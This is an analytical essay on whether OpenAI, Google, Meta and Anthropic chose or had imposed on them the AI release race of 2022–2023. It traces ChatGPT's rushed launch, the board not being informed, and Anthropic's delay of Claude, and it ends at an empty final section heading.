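# How the Release Decisions of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Started the AI Competition of 2022–2023

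## Who could have released a chatbot before November 2022, and what does it mean to say a race was imposed?

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that carries on a written conversation) that anyone could use by signing up for a free account. More than a million people tried it within five days, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a report in Fortune magazine. In December the New York Times reported a "code red" at Google, an emergency reordering of the company's work around AI. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and Google released its competing model, Gemini, in December.

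People at these firms have often explained the pace by pointing to their rivals, claiming that competition forces developers to move faster than they would like. A race here means competition in which firms release sooner, or check less, than they otherwise would in order not to fall behind rivals. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, made a version of this claim in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), warning of "competitive races that could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". That wording presents the race as the cause and the companies as responding to it. Whether that description fits 2022 and 2023 depends on what each company could have done instead, and so on what each already had.

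### Models, chatbots and release decisions

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, trained on an enormous amount of writing. At each step of training, the network guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the right guess more likely next time. After enough training, the model can continue nearly any passage plausibly, which lets it do a surprising range of tasks. If the passage is a question followed by the word "Answer", for example, the most likely continuation is an answer. When OpenAI (2020) first sold access to its model GPT-3, it told developers that they could "program" the model by showing it a few examples of the task. The first, general round of training is the most expensive. *LaMDA*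 (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's largest dialogue model took 1,024 specialised chips nearly 58 days to train on a collection of 1.56 trillion words.

After that process, a model continues text and has no particular habit of answering the person who typed it. Developers make a chat version with a second, shorter round of training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write both sides of sample conversations and trained the model on those. It then had people rank several replies to the same message, trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings, and adjusted the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scored highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google's LaMDA instead generates several candidate replies, a classifier trained on human safety labels removes the bad ones, and a ranking step picks the best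 of the rest. Neither method costs much compared with the original training. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, commented on a model that the company had tuned with human feedback and released that same week. Quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, he said the tuning took "very little" extra computing and data, and that people preferred the result although it was not "fundamentally more capable". So a firm that had already paid for a large model could make a chatbot for little more money. Making one that stayed truthful and inoffensive was harder. Thoppilan and colleagues found that making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but left its safety and factual accuracy far behind human performance, and that fine-tuning narrowed the gap without closing it.

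A release decision is a firm's choice of whether, when and in what form to let outsiders use a model, and it is separate from the decision to train one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety report, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The public got it seven months later, after testing and adjustment. Different staff do the two jobs as well. An OpenAI engineering manager told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, that one group trains the big models and another, formed in the summer of 2020, builds products on them. A company can keep a model in-house, run a narrow demonstration behind a waiting list, sell access through an API (which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back), open a website to everyone, or publish the weights, the file of trained parameters that lets anyone run the model on their own machines. Publishing the weights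 is the only one of these steps a firm can't reverse, which was among OpenAI's stated reasons for choosing an API.

### What each firm had by the autumn of 2022

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic each had a working chatbot, or every part of one, before ChatGPT. All four count as frontier firms, which build AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's models.

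Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, partly because they feared that Google, which had bought the London AI company DeepMind, would monopolize the most powerful AI. Because training was expensive, OpenAI later added a for-profit arm, and in June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 to developers it had approved. Each application had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI told applicants that open-ended products, which let a user generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as ChatGPT later did, were especially susceptible to misuse.

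According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 by March 2021, some of them for conversation, and they produced 4.5 billion words a day. People had been able to talk to OpenAI's technology through other companies' products for at least twenty months before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, the model series behind ChatGPT, finished training in early 2022, and developers could buy access to it before the public saw the chatbot. One version, text-davinci-003, went on sale on November 28. On November 30, OpenAI mainly changed the form of release, by offering a free conversational web page that it labelled a "research preview", meaning an early public trial rather than a finished product. In documents that Kahn saw, the company projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million.

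Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money, investing $1 billion in 2019 and a further $2 billion that stayed undisclosed until January 2023. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and in September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Bing had about 3% of the search market, against more than 90% for Google. Microsoft had also released a public chatbot, Tay, in 2016, but took it down within a day after users prompted it into praising Hitler (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*).

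Google had the longest head start. Its researchers invented the transformer, the network design that all these models use, in 2017, and the company announced LaMDA, a model trained on dialogue, in May 2021. According to VentureBeat's *Google demos LaMDA, a next generation AI for dialogue*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said then that LaMDA was "still in research and development" and in internal use. More than a year later, the public could use it only through AI Test Kitchen, an app with a waiting list that Google opened to small groups of Americans in August 2022. When the app reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) described three demonstrations, in which users could explore an imagined version of a place they named, have LaMDA break a goal into subtasks, or talk with it about "dogs and only dogs". Google had tested the model internally for a year and then had staff deliberately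 attack it. They found that it could still stereotype people by gender or cultural background, and Google said that its filters had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

Caution about the model only partly explains why Google held back. Employees told the Washington Post, in an article the Inquirer republished, that staff had for years sent memos about adding chat to the company's search engine, and some blamed its reluctance to ship on fear of bad publicity. Several senior researchers left, including Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and co-wrote the LaMDA paper. He started Character.AI, which lets anyone make a chatbot with a personality of their choosing. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, told the Post that the company had planned a full release for the end of 2022. This is only his account, but if he was right, Google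 was already preparing a public chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a free public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on August 5, 2022, three months before ChatGPT. It was open to adults in the United States, and Meta shared the model itself with researchers. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) recounted that within days the press had found it repeating antisemitic stereotypes and doubting that Joe Biden was president. Meta left it up. *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022) reported 70,000 conversations and that, where users gave feedback, they had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. The public was mostly indifferent. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the bot was boring "because it was made safe"; for example, it changed the subject if a user raised religion. No rival is on record as having hurried because of BlenderBot,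 so the availability of a free chatbot from a very large company was not enough to start a race.

Galactica, Meta's next attempt, was a set of models for scientists. Meta put a demonstration online on November 15, 2022, and promised that it could summarise papers and write encyclopedia articles. Researchers soon showed that it produced biased and false text, and Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reported the withdrawal. The team's notice of November 17, which *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces, said only that it had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still ask for the models. ChatGPT arrived thirteen days later with much the same fault, and OpenAI's launch post listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers first among its limitations. But the two companies had promised different things,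 and the public judged them differently. A Google employee told the Washington Post's reporters that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents. A flawed release could therefore do more damage to an incumbent than to OpenAI, and that difference has to count in judging what alternatives each firm had.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research.

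None of these companies was obviously behind. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, thought ChatGPT's underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, and that OpenAI's edge came from two years of feedback from public use. If he was right, the firms differed in November 2022 largely in their release decisions.

### Stable Diffusion and the public appetite

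Image generators gave the firms one good piece of evidence about how people would respond to a freely available AI model. On August 22, 2022, the London start-up Stability AI, with researchers from LMU Munich and the company Runway, released Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* let anyone download the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use, with a safety filter whose settings users could change. By mid-October, Stability AI (2022) counted more than 200,000 developers who had downloaded or licensed the model, and over a million registered users of its own image service, who had made 170 million images. These figures come from the company's press release about raising $101 million, so they are probably generous. OpenAI saw similar demand for its image generator, DALL·E 2, which it had opened to 200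 selected users in the spring. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, when its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million people making over 2 million images a day. By early November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) put those figures at 3 million and 4 million.

By the time ChatGPT launched, people in the industry could see that the public would rush to use a generative model that was easy to access. It was less clear that this applied to text models, given BlenderBot's poor reception. Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected about a tenth of the excitement ChatGPT received.

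### Three tests for an imposed race

The race was imposed on a firm if three conditions held: the firm faced real pressure, it had not created that pressure, and it had no viable alternative. A firm chose the race if it created the pressure itself or had a viable alternative. The answer can differ between firms, and for the same firm at different dates, so one company can choose a race that is then imposed on another.

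One question is whether the firm had a workable alternative, such as waiting, releasing to fewer people, or testing for longer. Holding back nearly always brings some loss, but an alternative was workable if the firm could have absorbed that loss and still carried on with its main business or purpose. A loss of users that would be minor for Google might put a start-up out of business. The judgement also has to rest on what the firm knew at the time.

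One test of whether a race was imposed on a firm is whether the pressure was real and existed before the firm acted. A rival's product on the market is real pressure, and so are departing staff or customers. A rumour about a rival's plans counts only as far as the firm had good grounds to believe it. A firm that launches something, provokes a response, and then cites that response as its reason for hurrying fails this test for the original launch, though it may pass for its later decisions.

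Whether a firm could foresee that its release would put pressure on others matters more to its responsibility for the race than to whether it acted freely. A firm that expected a small trial but set off a rush did create the pressure. Because it didn't do so knowingly, it chose to create that pressure only in a weaker sense.

DALL·E 2 is a useful earlier test of whether a race was imposed. A former OpenAI employee told Kahn that the company had limited access for fear of misuse, then reversed itself as soon as Midjourney, another image generator, and Stability AI launched rival products. OpenAI said it had widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safety systems. The dates are consistent with both accounts. The pressure was real and came from outside, but whether it forced OpenAI to act depends on whether the company could have kept the waiting list. It would have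 lost some users to its rivals, but it probably could have withstood that, since it had Microsoft's money and its main business was text. So if the former employee is right, OpenAI chose to race, whereas by its own account it would have opened access anyway and so wasn't racing.

Since one of the tests turns on what came first, the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to approved developers |
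| September 22, 2020 | OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft |
| May 18, 2021 | Google announces LaMDA |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training a GPT-3.5 model, later the basis of ChatGPT |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
| August 5, 2022 | Meta opens BlenderBot 3 to adults in the US |
| August 22, 2022 | Stability AI and partners release Stable Diffusion |
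| August 25, 2022 | Google opens AI Test Kitchen to small groups in the US |
| September 2022 | OpenAI drops the DALL·E waiting list |
| November 15–17, 2022 | Meta launches and withdraws the Galactica demonstration |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | The New York Times reports Google's "code red" |
| January 23, 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI announce a larger partnership, reportedly worth up to $10 billion |
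| February 6, 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic opens Claude to customers |
| March 21, 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the US and UK |
| July 18, 2023 | Meta releases the weights of its Llama 2 models |
| December 6, 2023 | Google releases the first version of Gemini |

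## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT when it did?

In the early autumn of 2022, OpenAI had no plan to launch a chatbot that year. Its staff were preparing GPT-4, which had finished training in August, and expected to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Three people with inside knowledge described these plans to the New York Times for a February 2023 article, which Khaleej Times reprinted. Altman later confirmed the outline in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), saying that the target for GPT-4 had been January and that OpenAI had originally meant its chatbot to run on that model. OpenAI instead gave its staff two weeks to release a chatbot on GPT-3.5, a model they no longer thought very good.

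### From shelved project to two-week sprint

The chatbot was nearly a year old when OpenAI released it. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, published two years after the launch, staff said it grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a model searched the internet and wrote up answers. They liked WebGPT's conversational interface, attached a similar one to GPT-3.5, and called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5". Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it sold access to GPT-3, but thought the model too weak. Later, he said, it noticed that developers were chatting with its models on a page meant for testing them, simply because they found it interesting. He also said that copywriting was the only field where customers managed to build real companies on GPT-3.

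Few people at OpenAI were excited about the chatbot. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in early 2023, in an article quoted by Willison (2025). Forbes reported that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. People interviewed by The Verge remember a similar argument over whether to offer help with meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted to keep the product general. According to Forbes, OpenAI returned to the chatbot in November, after the specialised tools had failed to catch on with its own staff and while programs like Stable Diffusion were setting off an AI boom.

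The executives didn't agree easily. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, later told CNBC that some weeks before the launch they spent a whole meeting on whether to release the tool at all, which he found remarkable because Altman usually moves quickly from topic to topic. According to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, OpenAI was short of GPUs, the chips that run the models, and thought of itself as a company that made tools for developers and businesses. Altman was for "just trying it" and believed there was something important and personal about talking to a model in text.

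OpenAI had little evidence that a chatbot would succeed. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped and Galactica was collapsing. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier that year, to almost no interest. The team lent a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, recalls that about a tenth of them used it every day. Two of the testers, both start-up founders, talked to it for twelve to sixteen hours a day. The team later took this as a sign of lasting appeal, but at the time one could reasonably have concluded the opposite, since about 90% of the testers did not use it daily.

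In mid-November an executive told staff to release the chatbot, free to the public, in two weeks. According to The New York Times, the launch came thirteen days after the order, which dates the order to about November 17, the day Meta took Galactica down. Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim credit Schulman with the deciding vote, with Altman on his side. Altman says that most people were against the release and that he finally said "Let's do it." In both accounts, senior people overruled considerable internal doubt.

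The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim told The Verge that most of the system already existed but nobody had tested it for security weaknesses, so they spent much of the fortnight on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Altman remembers coming back from a holiday to learn that the launch was a day away at most and the product was still called "Chat with GPT-3.5". He said "Absolutely not", and they immediately chose ChatGPT instead.

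### Rivals, feedback or a gentler introduction to GPT-4

Insiders who spoke anonymously have brought up rivals. People who gave their names have mostly talked about users.

The New York Times article reported that some executives feared other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also reasoned that releasing an old model quickly would bring in feedback to improve the new one. In *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of the company, the journalist Karen Hao links this fear to a rumour inside OpenAI that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, and reports that Anthropic had no such plan.

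OpenAI may therefore have hurried to beat a launch that nobody was preparing. But the rumour was wrong only about Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic did have a working chatbot, and OpenAI's executives knew its founders' abilities well from the founders' time at OpenAI. Anyone who heard the rumour in November 2022 would have had no reason to find it absurd, and probably no quick way to check it.

In Altman's 2025 account, he and a few others had started to worry about releasing GPT-4 and the chat interface on the same day. People who had seen neither would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a computer succeeds if people talking to it can't tell it from a human. They thought it better to release the interface first with a weaker model. Since GPT-4 was due in January, the chatbot had to go out before the holidays. Altman does not mention any rival. As Fedus and Kim remember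 it, Schulman's reason was that people should get their hands on AI quickly.

Altman has firsthand knowledge of the decision, and he was already giving the same explanation to reporters in 2023, so he didn't invent it years later. But he was describing a decision that had turned out very well, and a wish to ease society into a new technology sounds better than fear of a competitor, especially from a company that began as a nonprofit. The anonymous insiders spoke within about ten weeks of the launch, when their memories were fresh, but outsiders can't judge how senior they were or what grievances they had. The insiders also attributed the fear of rivals only to "some" executives.

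A rumour about Anthropic would explain the two-week rush, but so would a January date for GPT-4 with Christmas in between. The reversal in November is more informative. If OpenAI wanted to separate the chat interface from GPT-4, it had as much reason to do so in August, when GPT-4 finished training, as in November. Yet if Forbes is right, OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn, then changed its mind within a couple of months. Forbes suggests two possible reasons, the disappointing specialised tools and the excitement over Stable Diffusion, and the rumour is a third. Perhaps Altman needed that long to win the argument, but Lightcap describes a single long debate weeks before the launch, which makes gradual persuasion less likely.

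OpenAI probably released ChatGPT when it did for several reasons, including worry about competitors. If so, it was already racing a month before Google declared its emergency, against a competitor that had not yet begun to race.

### What OpenAI expected, and how many people came

On the evening of November 29, Brockman hosted drinks for the team. He later told the New York Times that he had expected the release to get "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". The Times printed this in a December 2023 account of the year, which New Savanna's *Cage match in valley 2 Google suits up* (2023) excerpts.

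Other forecasts were only a little higher. In a poll on the company's Slack, most employees guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when somebody suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that the highest guess in a betting pool on the first week's users was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). In her book, Hao reports guesses from a few thousand to tens of thousands and says the engineers set up enough server capacity for 100,000 users.

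Accounts of modest expectations are suspect because they are pleasant to tell once a product has succeeded, and the details of these accounts don't quite match. The server capacity is better evidence than the guesses because OpenAI set it before it knew the outcome. The company prepared for 100,000 users, which would have been foolish if it had privately expected millions. Altman now says he thought ChatGPT would do well, though no one foresaw how well, and that is consistent with the preparations.

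Users in Japan overloaded the site within hours of ChatGPT's release, while the team in San Francisco slept. A million people signed up in five days, about ten times what the servers were meant to hold, and engineers took computing power from other projects to keep the service going. Altman said on Twitter that each conversation cost OpenAI "single-digit cents", and the New York Times estimated the total at millions of dollars a week. OpenAI had no income from ChatGPT until it began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. The limited server capacity and lack of income make more sense if OpenAI saw ChatGPT as an experiment that would stay small than if it had pinned its hopes on the product.

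ChatGPT's growth over the next two months is less certain than most accounts suggest. The usual figure is 100 million users by the end of January 2023, which the New York Times used that December. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, traces it to Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic partly from data that browser extensions collect. But in February 2023, two people who knew OpenAI's own numbers had told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison found that much more reliable, and he is probably right, since they were reporting the company's count and Similarweb was extrapolating from a sample. The Verge also used 30 million in a 2024 retrospective. Lightcap's interview, about a year after the launch, gave roughly 100 million users a week, so ChatGPT did reach that number, but the evidence that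 it did so in two months is weak.

For the question of foresight the difference hardly matters. Thirty million is three hundred times the highest guess in the betting pool.

### Who was not told

According to Hao and Warzel, the launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees who weren't working on it, including some in safety roles, didn't notice it. The launch team red-teamed the product, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike had helped shape how the chatbot behaved, but much of the safety staff had no part in the decision to release it.

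Unusually, a nonprofit board controlled the company that made and sold OpenAI's products, so that someone without a financial stake could overrule it. Altman sat on that board, but the members outside OpenAI's management learned of ChatGPT from the internet.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT was released, said publicly in 2024 that the board had learned of the release on Twitter, as Javier Márquez reported in *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped to found and fund. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) adds that she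 wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman didn't want to help the directors oversee him.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" that something so big had happened "without any semblance of board communication". It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. Tasha McCauley, a third director, also testified that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she complained more broadly that the board could not supervise the business if it couldn't trust what the business told it.

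None of the three is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley were on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and lost their seats when he returned. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Her testimony also differed slightly from her earlier deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer mocked her for it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman rejected the picture of him as dishonest, testifying that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Still, three people with different histories gave the same answer on whether the board heard about the release beforehand, and Toner had given it two years before the trial.

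They objected to the board not being told. None of them testified that the board would have stopped the launch, and Zilis's concern came after ChatGPT had become a "massive thing". If Altman really thought of it as a small trial of an existing model, he may not have considered it the board's business. That excuse is less convincing because the executives had just spent an entire meeting on the question and disagreed about it, which made the decision important enough to email the directors about.

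The trial didn't produce a ruling on any of this. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had missed a three-year deadline, so the jury never reached the merits, as Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The merits concerned whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken their promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). The court was not asked whether they should have launched a chatbot in November 2022. Musk promised to appeal. The outcome therefore doesn't show that OpenAI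 handled the launch well or that the directors' testimony was unreliable.

### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI thought releasing ChatGPT was better than finishing GPT-4 in private and then giving the world a much more capable system, in a form anyone could use, all at once. Releasing weaker systems first lets schools, employers and governments find out what the technology does while mistakes still do fairly little harm, and lets the developer learn how people misuse it. People at OpenAI called this the iterative deployment hypothesis. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, has compared AI with the industrial revolution, which was good for the world but brought decades of poverty and lost work before societies adjusted. OpenAI hoped to make the adjustment to AI less painful.

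Much of this explanation is convincing. Private testing would not have shown that students would hand in the model's essays, or that schools would respond within weeks by banning it. Feedback did improve the product, and the team began releasing updates within weeks, for instance to shorten the chatbot's answers. The company would also have struggled with a bigger launch. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI barely kept the service running, and that the extra demand for a GPT-4 chatbot would have made this much harder.

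OpenAI could also point out that it was already selling developers access to GPT-3.5, so anyone who wanted to produce spam or propaganda with a language model could have found a way. On this argument, the risks already existed, and ChatGPT only added a web page that was easier to use.

These two defences are hard to reconcile. If the web page changed little, OpenAI had no need to introduce it separately from GPT-4 so that the public could get used to it. If the public did need that time, the page was a big step in its own right, and the earlier sale of GPT-3.5 to developers doesn't show that releasing it was safe. The user numbers and OpenAI's own past practice support the second view. ChatGPT was the kind of open-ended product that OpenAI had warned its developers about in 2020, and this time no reviewer stood between the model and the public. Part of the argument can still be defended,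 because ChatGPT gave determined abusers little they couldn't already get. But it changed what ordinary people, investors and rival firms thought was possible.

The planned timetable was also rather short for a policy of letting society adapt. OpenAI intended to release GPT-4 in January, some weeks after ChatGPT, though the actual gap was three and a half months. Any gap is better than none, but it is hard to think of an institution that could adjust in either period.

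The largest difficulty is that gradual release helps only if rivals don't speed up in response. If each modest step prompts other firms to launch sooner, the public meets the technology earlier and in a milder form, but has less time before the stronger forms arrive, and the firms have less time to test them. Whether OpenAI's approach gave the public and the firms more time or less depends on how rivals behaved afterwards and on whether they would have sped up anyway.

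### Pressure, alternatives and intent

OpenAI faced very little outside pressure to release ChatGPT. No competitor had a popular chatbot. Meta's had flopped, and Google's was still a limited demonstration. Some pressure came from a plausible rumour, but it turned out to be false. Stable Diffusion was a real success, but it competed with DALL·E 2, and it encouraged the release of a chatbot more than it threatened one.

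OpenAI also had the obvious alternative of keeping to its own schedule. If Anthropic had then launched in December, OpenAI could have answered with a far stronger model soon afterwards. ChatGPT was free, so waiting would have lost no sales. As a middle course, OpenAI could have used a waiting list, as it had at first with DALL·E 2, extended the trial with friends and relatives, or spent another month on testing. It deliberately chose a looser approach. Some executives, including Altman, had found the restrictions on DALL·E 2 heavy-handed, so they gave ChatGPT more freedom to talk about sensitive subjects, as a matter of taste and not because a competitor had forced them to.

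The argument on the other side is that OpenAI was in a weak position. It had a few hundred employees, was losing money heavily, and depended on Microsoft. Releasing a chatbot second might have meant losing staff, publicity and the next investment. Later events give this worry some support, because ChatGPT has kept its early lead. It had 300 million weekly users two years after its release, and its name became nearly synonymous with the technology. A rival that launched first might have taken that position.

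But this argument depends on what the executives believed in November 2022, and their forecasts weaken it. They expected at most 100,000 users, so they would not have thought that the company's survival depended on getting them. They also had no reason to think a rival's chatbot would do better than theirs unless the rival had a better model, and GPT-4 was their answer to that. At most, the release was an easy precaution in case a forecast was wrong, and OpenAI could have chosen not to take it. A document showing that Microsoft had made its next investment conditional on a quick launch would change this conclusion, but neither Altman nor the insiders who spoke to the New York Times gave money as the reason.

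On the evidence so far, OpenAI released ChatGPT by choice, whichever account of its motive is right. If fear of Anthropic drove the decision, the company acted on a rumour when it could have waited. If Altman's account is complete, OpenAI faced little or no outside pressure and was simply following its own policy.

The release put pressure on other companies, but that doesn't show that OpenAI set out to start a race. The New York Times's account of the following year, drawn from interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, says big firms had held back for fear of rogue chatbots and legal trouble, and that their leaders set those fears aside once ChatGPT was out. Google issued its emergency order within weeks. But OpenAI had provisioned servers for only 100,000 people, which it would be unlikely to do if it meant to alarm Google. The people who planned the launch thought it would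 most likely be met with indifference or contempt. Nick Turley, who ran the product, said he wouldn't have shipped it just before a holiday if he had expected a big success.

Ignorance only partly excuses them. Some of the same executives had worried that a rival's chatbot would upstage OpenAI, so they knew that a launch could put pressure on other firms and could have asked what their own would do to Google or Anthropic. They had also watched the public rush to image generators that summer, which, if Forbes is right, helped to change their minds about the chatbot. They had enough information to predict the effect of their launch but apparently had no interest in doing so. A board with time to ask might have raised the question, which is one practical reason why the absence of one matters.

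In December, after OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users, Brockman tweeted that it now had two million. Altman thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth and asked him to delete the tweet. According to people familiar with Altman's views, he feared that too much excitement would bring a backlash from regulators and raise expectations for the next model.

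## Why did Anthropic hold Claude back, and what does that show?

Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but didn't open it to customers until March 14, 2023. Anthropic is the closest comparison to OpenAI because many of the same people built the technology at both firms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research, and Anthropic credits its founding team with leading the work to train GPT-3. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020. Fortune (2023) reported that he left to build a more trusted model. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine, reports that the company had about 50 staff when Claude was ready and was the least well financed of the frontier firms. OpenAI's best argument for hurrying, that a small company losing money couldn't risk coming second, therefore applied more strongly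 to Anthropic.

### What Anthropic has said about the decision

Anthropic first publicly explained the delay on March 8, 2023, six days before Claude's release. It said that it had trained a first version in spring 2022 and had chosen to keep it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It also said that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" was smaller. Anthropic did not claim to have prevented a race, but its remark about the gap makes little sense unless it was worried about its effect on others. If it had only wanted to keep its staff on research, it wouldn't have mattered how Claude compared with what the public could already use. In the same passage, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

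By 2024, the main reason given for holding Claude back was concern about a race. Perrigo wrote that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing Claude, kept it in-house for more safety testing, and did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

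Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in early 2025. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that Anthropic delayed Claude by "roughly six months" because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of the model's safety properties, and because it wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to start a race.

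In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), meaning that the capability already existed but hardly anyone had used it yet. Only a couple of companies could see how powerful the models were. Anthropic waited until another company released a chatbot and then felt free to release its own.

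The accounts differ on when Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic wrote that it did so in spring 2022, while Perrigo wrote that it had just finished in the summer. They may be describing different stages of the work, since a company can train a model and then spend months turning it into a chatbot. The length of the delay before Claude's release in March 2023 depends on the starting point. Counting from the spring gives most of a year. Perrigo puts the decision to hold Claude back about three months before ChatGPT's release, around the end of August, and counting from then gives Amodei's six months.

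A less flattering reason may also be that Anthropic did not yet have the infrastructure to serve the public. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) is a machine-made summary of an interview that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on GPT-3, gave to the start-up investor Y Combinator in August 2025. According to the summary, a version of Claude ran inside the messaging program Slack in mid-2022, and Anthropic held it back partly for lack of infrastructure and partly because it was uncertain about the effect on society. This is weak evidence because these aren't Brown's own words, but the infrastructure reason is plausible. OpenAI barely kept ChatGPT running with Microsoft's computers behind it, and a company of 50 people would probably have done worse.

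These reasons could all be true, but over three years the emphasis has moved from research, to doubts about starting a race, to a settled fear of an arms race. After ChatGPT's success, a race was the obvious thing to have feared, and Amodei, like Altman, was retelling a decision that had come to look admirable. The 2023 remark about the gap is the best evidence that Amodei didn't invent the concern afterwards, although Anthropic wrote it more than three months after ChatGPT came out.

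### Claude as a costly signal

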